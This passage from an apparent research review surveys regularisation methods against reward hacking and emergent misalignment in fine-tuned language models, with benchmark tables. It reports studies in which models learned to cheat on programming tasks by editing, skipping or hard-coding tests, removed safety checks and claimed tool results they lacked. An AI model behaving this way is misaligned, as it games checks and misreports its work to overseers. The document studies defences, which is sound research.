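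Le and colleagues' weighting method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 43.0% with one training set, and from 41.2% to 42.3% with another. The gains were larger on logic puzzles, where a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 42% to 63%. They measured task accuracy and training stability, but not reward hacking. Their weights might slow an exploit that begins with unusual symbols, but would probably do little against a wrong answer in a box, because it consists of likely tokens.

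SAM can also help with a known problem in DPO, which sometimes lowers the probability of the preferred responses it should encourage. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) perturb only the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to training time, whereas full SAM would nearly double it. Their method raised a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against the supervised model on summarisation from 84.2% to 89.6%.

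Luo and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse harmful requests. It refused 72.3% of test requests before this training, 70.8% after ordinary DPO and 75.4% after DPO with their method. These experiments measure response quality and refusals but do not track a proxy reward against a gold reward. They also suggest that the best place for the perturbation depends on the training method. Ackermann and colleagues left the embedding and output layers unperturbed, and perturbing every layer gave worse results at three of the four penalty strengths they tried.

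### Flattening the reward for image generators

The closest parallel to a reward-hacking test comes from text-to-image diffusion models. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image greatly alter a network's output. They replace the score r(x) of an image x with the lowest score among nearby images:

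$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho} r(x+e) \approx r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

An image whose high score depends on a fragile pattern of pixels therefore loses most of its advantage. The full method also perturbs the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, much like SAM. The reward model needs no retraining.

The flatness argument suits images better than text because pixel values are continuous and give a natural measure of distance between images. Small changes to the pixels usually leave a picture's quality unchanged, so if they cause a large jump in the reward score, that is good evidence of an error in the reward model.

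Kim and Sim trained generators on one reward model, HPSv2, and evaluated them with two others, PickScore and ImageReward. For a training method called AlignProp, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results on one set of prompts were:

| Generator | HPSv2.1 (same family as the training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
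| AlignProp with the flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary training raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered PickScore, a mild sign of overoptimisation. Training with the flattened reward improved all three scores. It also raised the proxy score much more than ordinary training did, so the method did not protect the generator simply by limiting how much it learned. Gains in the other experiments were usually smaller, but larger generators also improved.

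During one training run, sharper rewards correlated with lower scores from the evaluators (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). Sharpness and quality can both change steadily during training, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments that changed the reward. Like HPSv2, the evaluators were trained on human preferences, so they may share some of its errors. Seventeen human raters generally favoured Kim and Sim's method, but Kim and Sim consider this comparison too small for a definite conclusion.

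## Regularisers tested against harm that spreads from narrow training data

Regularisation usually aims to make a model generalise further, but some language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers generalise too far and give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The best defences nearly eliminate this spread. A KL penalty can too, but one strong enough to do so often blocks much of the intended learning. Nearly all the tests used supervised fine-tuning, and there appears to be no published test of dropout for this purpose.

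### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), this happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

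*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not cause harmful behaviour to spread, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the spread.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wrong answers in a quarter of the health data were enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up three quarters of the code data. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

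The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the misaligned models. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to teach the model to act as a harmful character, who would give bad answers on any subject.

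Reinforcement learning can have the same result. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. Misalignment increased during training, although the model received scores rather than examples of bad answers.

### Training on reward hacks

Those graders rewarded bad answers deliberately, so models that learn to cheat are a better example of the problem of a flawed reward. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, this caused emergent misalignment even without harmful content, but the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

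Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated by changing tests, skipping them or hard-coding expected results. They also examined an o3-mini family model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader did not detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time, while the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

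Both cheating models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which counts only malicious, illegal or unethical responses. But they claimed to have answers that required tools they lacked, and removed safety checks to improve efficiency, more often than models that had not learned to cheat. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also invented more facts about events it could not know about. Reward hacking on real programming tasks therefore made these models more deceptive without making them openly malicious. A policy that learns to put wrong answers in a box might similarly become less honest on other tasks, though no one has tested this.

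### Five defences on four datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five ways to stop the spread during supervised fine-tuning:

- A KL penalty, with coefficient λ, keeps the model's predictions on the fine-tuning examples close to the original model's.
- LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the new and original models' internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
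- Preventive steering adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations under an evil system prompt and under a helpful one. Because the vector already pushes the model towards bad answers, training has less reason to move the weights in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting does the same with words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
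- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful conversations, here equal to 5% of the training data.

They also developed a way to choose the conversations for interleaving. It compares the average loss per token on each answer under the original model, L₀, with the average under several misaligned models, L_mis:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_0}{L_0+\varepsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that stops answers with very low L₀ from dominating. A loss of 1.0 under the original model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones gives a score of about 0.5. High-scoring answers are those that a misaligned model finds unusually hard to predict, so training on them works against misalignment. The method excludes refusals, because including them made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

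The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They then measured harmful answers to 24 unrelated prompts and to held-out questions from the training subject. On the training subject, a high rate of harmful answers counts as success, because giving such answers was the task. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

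| Defence | Harmful answers, unrelated questions | Incoherent answers, unrelated questions | Harmful answers, training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
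| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Selected interleaving was the only defence that removed nearly all the unrelated harm, kept the trained behaviour and reduced incoherence. LDIFS had almost no effect. Its results were nearly the same at every coefficient from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty may have been too weak to test whether staying close in feature space helps.

Each result comes from a single run. The advantage of selecting conversations over choosing them at random was smaller in a model with 32 billion parameters. With 5% extra data, unrelated harm in that model fell from an average of 30.3% to 5.2% with random conversations and 4.5% with selected ones. With 50% extra data, the rates were 1.0% and 0.3%.

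### The cost of a KL penalty

The KL penalty's cost depended on what the model was learning. The table below separates insecure code from the average of the three advice datasets:

| KL coefficient | Code, unrelated harm | Code, trained behaviour | Advice, unrelated harm | Advice, trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 51.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
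| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 17.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 0.04% | 3.6% |

When the training data was code, a regularisation coefficient of 0.03 removed most of the spread of harm with almost no downside. When it was advice, a similar effect required a coefficient of about 0.1, and the model then learned only slightly more than half of the intended behaviour.

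Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the defences stop models from learning harmless tasks. In one task, they changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols. With a KL penalty of 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, as it was before training. None of the other defences reduced accuracy substantially compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

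The loss formula alone does not predict such a complete failure. Suppose the right token has a probability of one in a million under the original model. With a coefficient of 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the new model gives that token a probability of about 69%. Five such tokens in a row would still come out right about 15% of the time. The code's scaling may have made the penalty stronger than the coefficient suggests, or training may have ended too early.

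The KL penalty did not prevent the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. This task required new knowledge but did not require the model to contradict something it had learned thoroughly.

A developer could also measure the KL divergence on unrelated prompts instead of the training examples. The penalty would then limit changes to behaviour that should stay the same, and interfere less with the task.

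The reinforcement learning results cover only the cost of the defences. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics and measured its accuracy, but not whether it became misaligned:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% |
| GRPO without a defence | 90.7% |
| With a KL penalty of 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With a KL penalty of 1 | 61.3% |
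| With 5% interleaved data | 91.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With preventive steering at the strength used above | 38.3% |

Preventive steering worked well in supervised training but ruined this reinforcement learning run. A likely reason is that the evil vector distorts the responses the policy generates and then trains on, whereas supervised training uses fixed demonstrations.

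### Stopping early and the word "overfitting"

Schreiber and Goldstein tested two of the simplest regularisers, early stopping and a lower learning rate. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Another model then scored the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

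Misalignment appeared in seven runs, counting each seed separately. In five of them, the model had already learned at least 90% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% by step 8 of 40. Checkpoints were not available for GPT-4o, so the researchers cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

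These checkpoints may not be entirely safe, because the method accepts any checkpoint that does not differ statistically significantly from secure-code training. Early stopping also failed with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of training, and none could retain 90% of task performance without misalignment. The KL results show the same pattern. The spread of misalignment is easy to separate from learning to write insecure code but hard to separate from learning to give bad advice.

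Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting, but emergent misalignment is a different problem, because the model learns a lesson that is too broad rather than too specific to the training examples. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of its task. These models had been trained to give bad answers, and they also gave them to held-out questions from the training subject. A developer who monitored only held-out performance on the task would therefore see nothing wrong.

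Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment generally increased as training loss fell. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, and looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite an equal or lower loss. On their largest set of questions, the biggest difference in alignment between such runs was about 2 points out of 100. Changing the schedule did not lead to a narrower solution, so in this setup the main way to reduce the harm was to learn less of the task.

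### Penalising a few internal features

A penalty can be more selective if it applies only to the features behind the harm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare a Llama model with 8 billion parameters before and after it became misaligned. They kept 20 features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

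$$\lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where z_k is the strength of feature k in the new model and z_k^base its strength in the original. If a feature starts at 2, raising it to 3 costs λ, while lowering it to 1 costs nothing. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies in the other direction.

Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. The researchers then used the same 20 features in six other subject areas. On average, misalignment fell by 93% and performance on the training task by about 4%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This was a better trade-off than they got from a KL penalty, inoculation prompting or steering.

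Misalignment returned when training continued for several epochs, even with a strong penalty and even when the researchers froze all the layers after the penalised one. Further tests suggested that other features, in the same layer or earlier, were producing it instead. Adding some of these features to the penalty reduced the misalignment again.

A related method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, removes selected directions from the activations during training and restores them afterwards. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

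### Small updates, dropout and weight decay

Restricting the size of the update does not prevent harm from spreading. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments that produced emergent misalignment with LoRA matrices of rank one, the smallest possible, in only a few layers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes a case in which harm spread only when the fine-tuning method had limited capacity.

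Dropout and weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at every step) remain untested. Kaczér and colleagues and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) both set dropout to zero and weight decay to 0.01 throughout, and Schreiber and Goldstein also trained without dropout.

The linear model from the discussion of image classifiers gives some idea of what dropout might do. Suppose a model learns to give bad medical advice using two features, one active only on medical questions and the other active on every question. To fit the training data, their contributions must add up to 1. On an unrelated question only the general feature is active, so its contribution is the amount of harm that spreads.

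If the general feature is three times as large as the medical one, gradient descent from zero gives it 0.9 of the total. Dropout at 10% evens out the contributions and reduces the spread to 0.47. If the medical feature is the larger one, ordinary training gives a spread of only 0.1, and dropout raises it to 0.47. In both cases, an L2 penalty on the weights leaves the proportions unchanged. So does a penalty on the model's output for the training examples, which is roughly how the KL penalty works. Mixing in unrelated questions with good answers removes the spread by driving the general feature's weight to zero, and the model can still learn the whole task through the medical feature.

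Real models may be closer to the first case. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and gives a more stable solution. Dropout might then reduce the spread of harm, but weight noise and gradient penalties could increase it, because both favour stable solutions and the more stable solution here is the broadly misaligned one. Zhang and colleagues plan to measure sharpness in future work, which would be a first step towards testing this.
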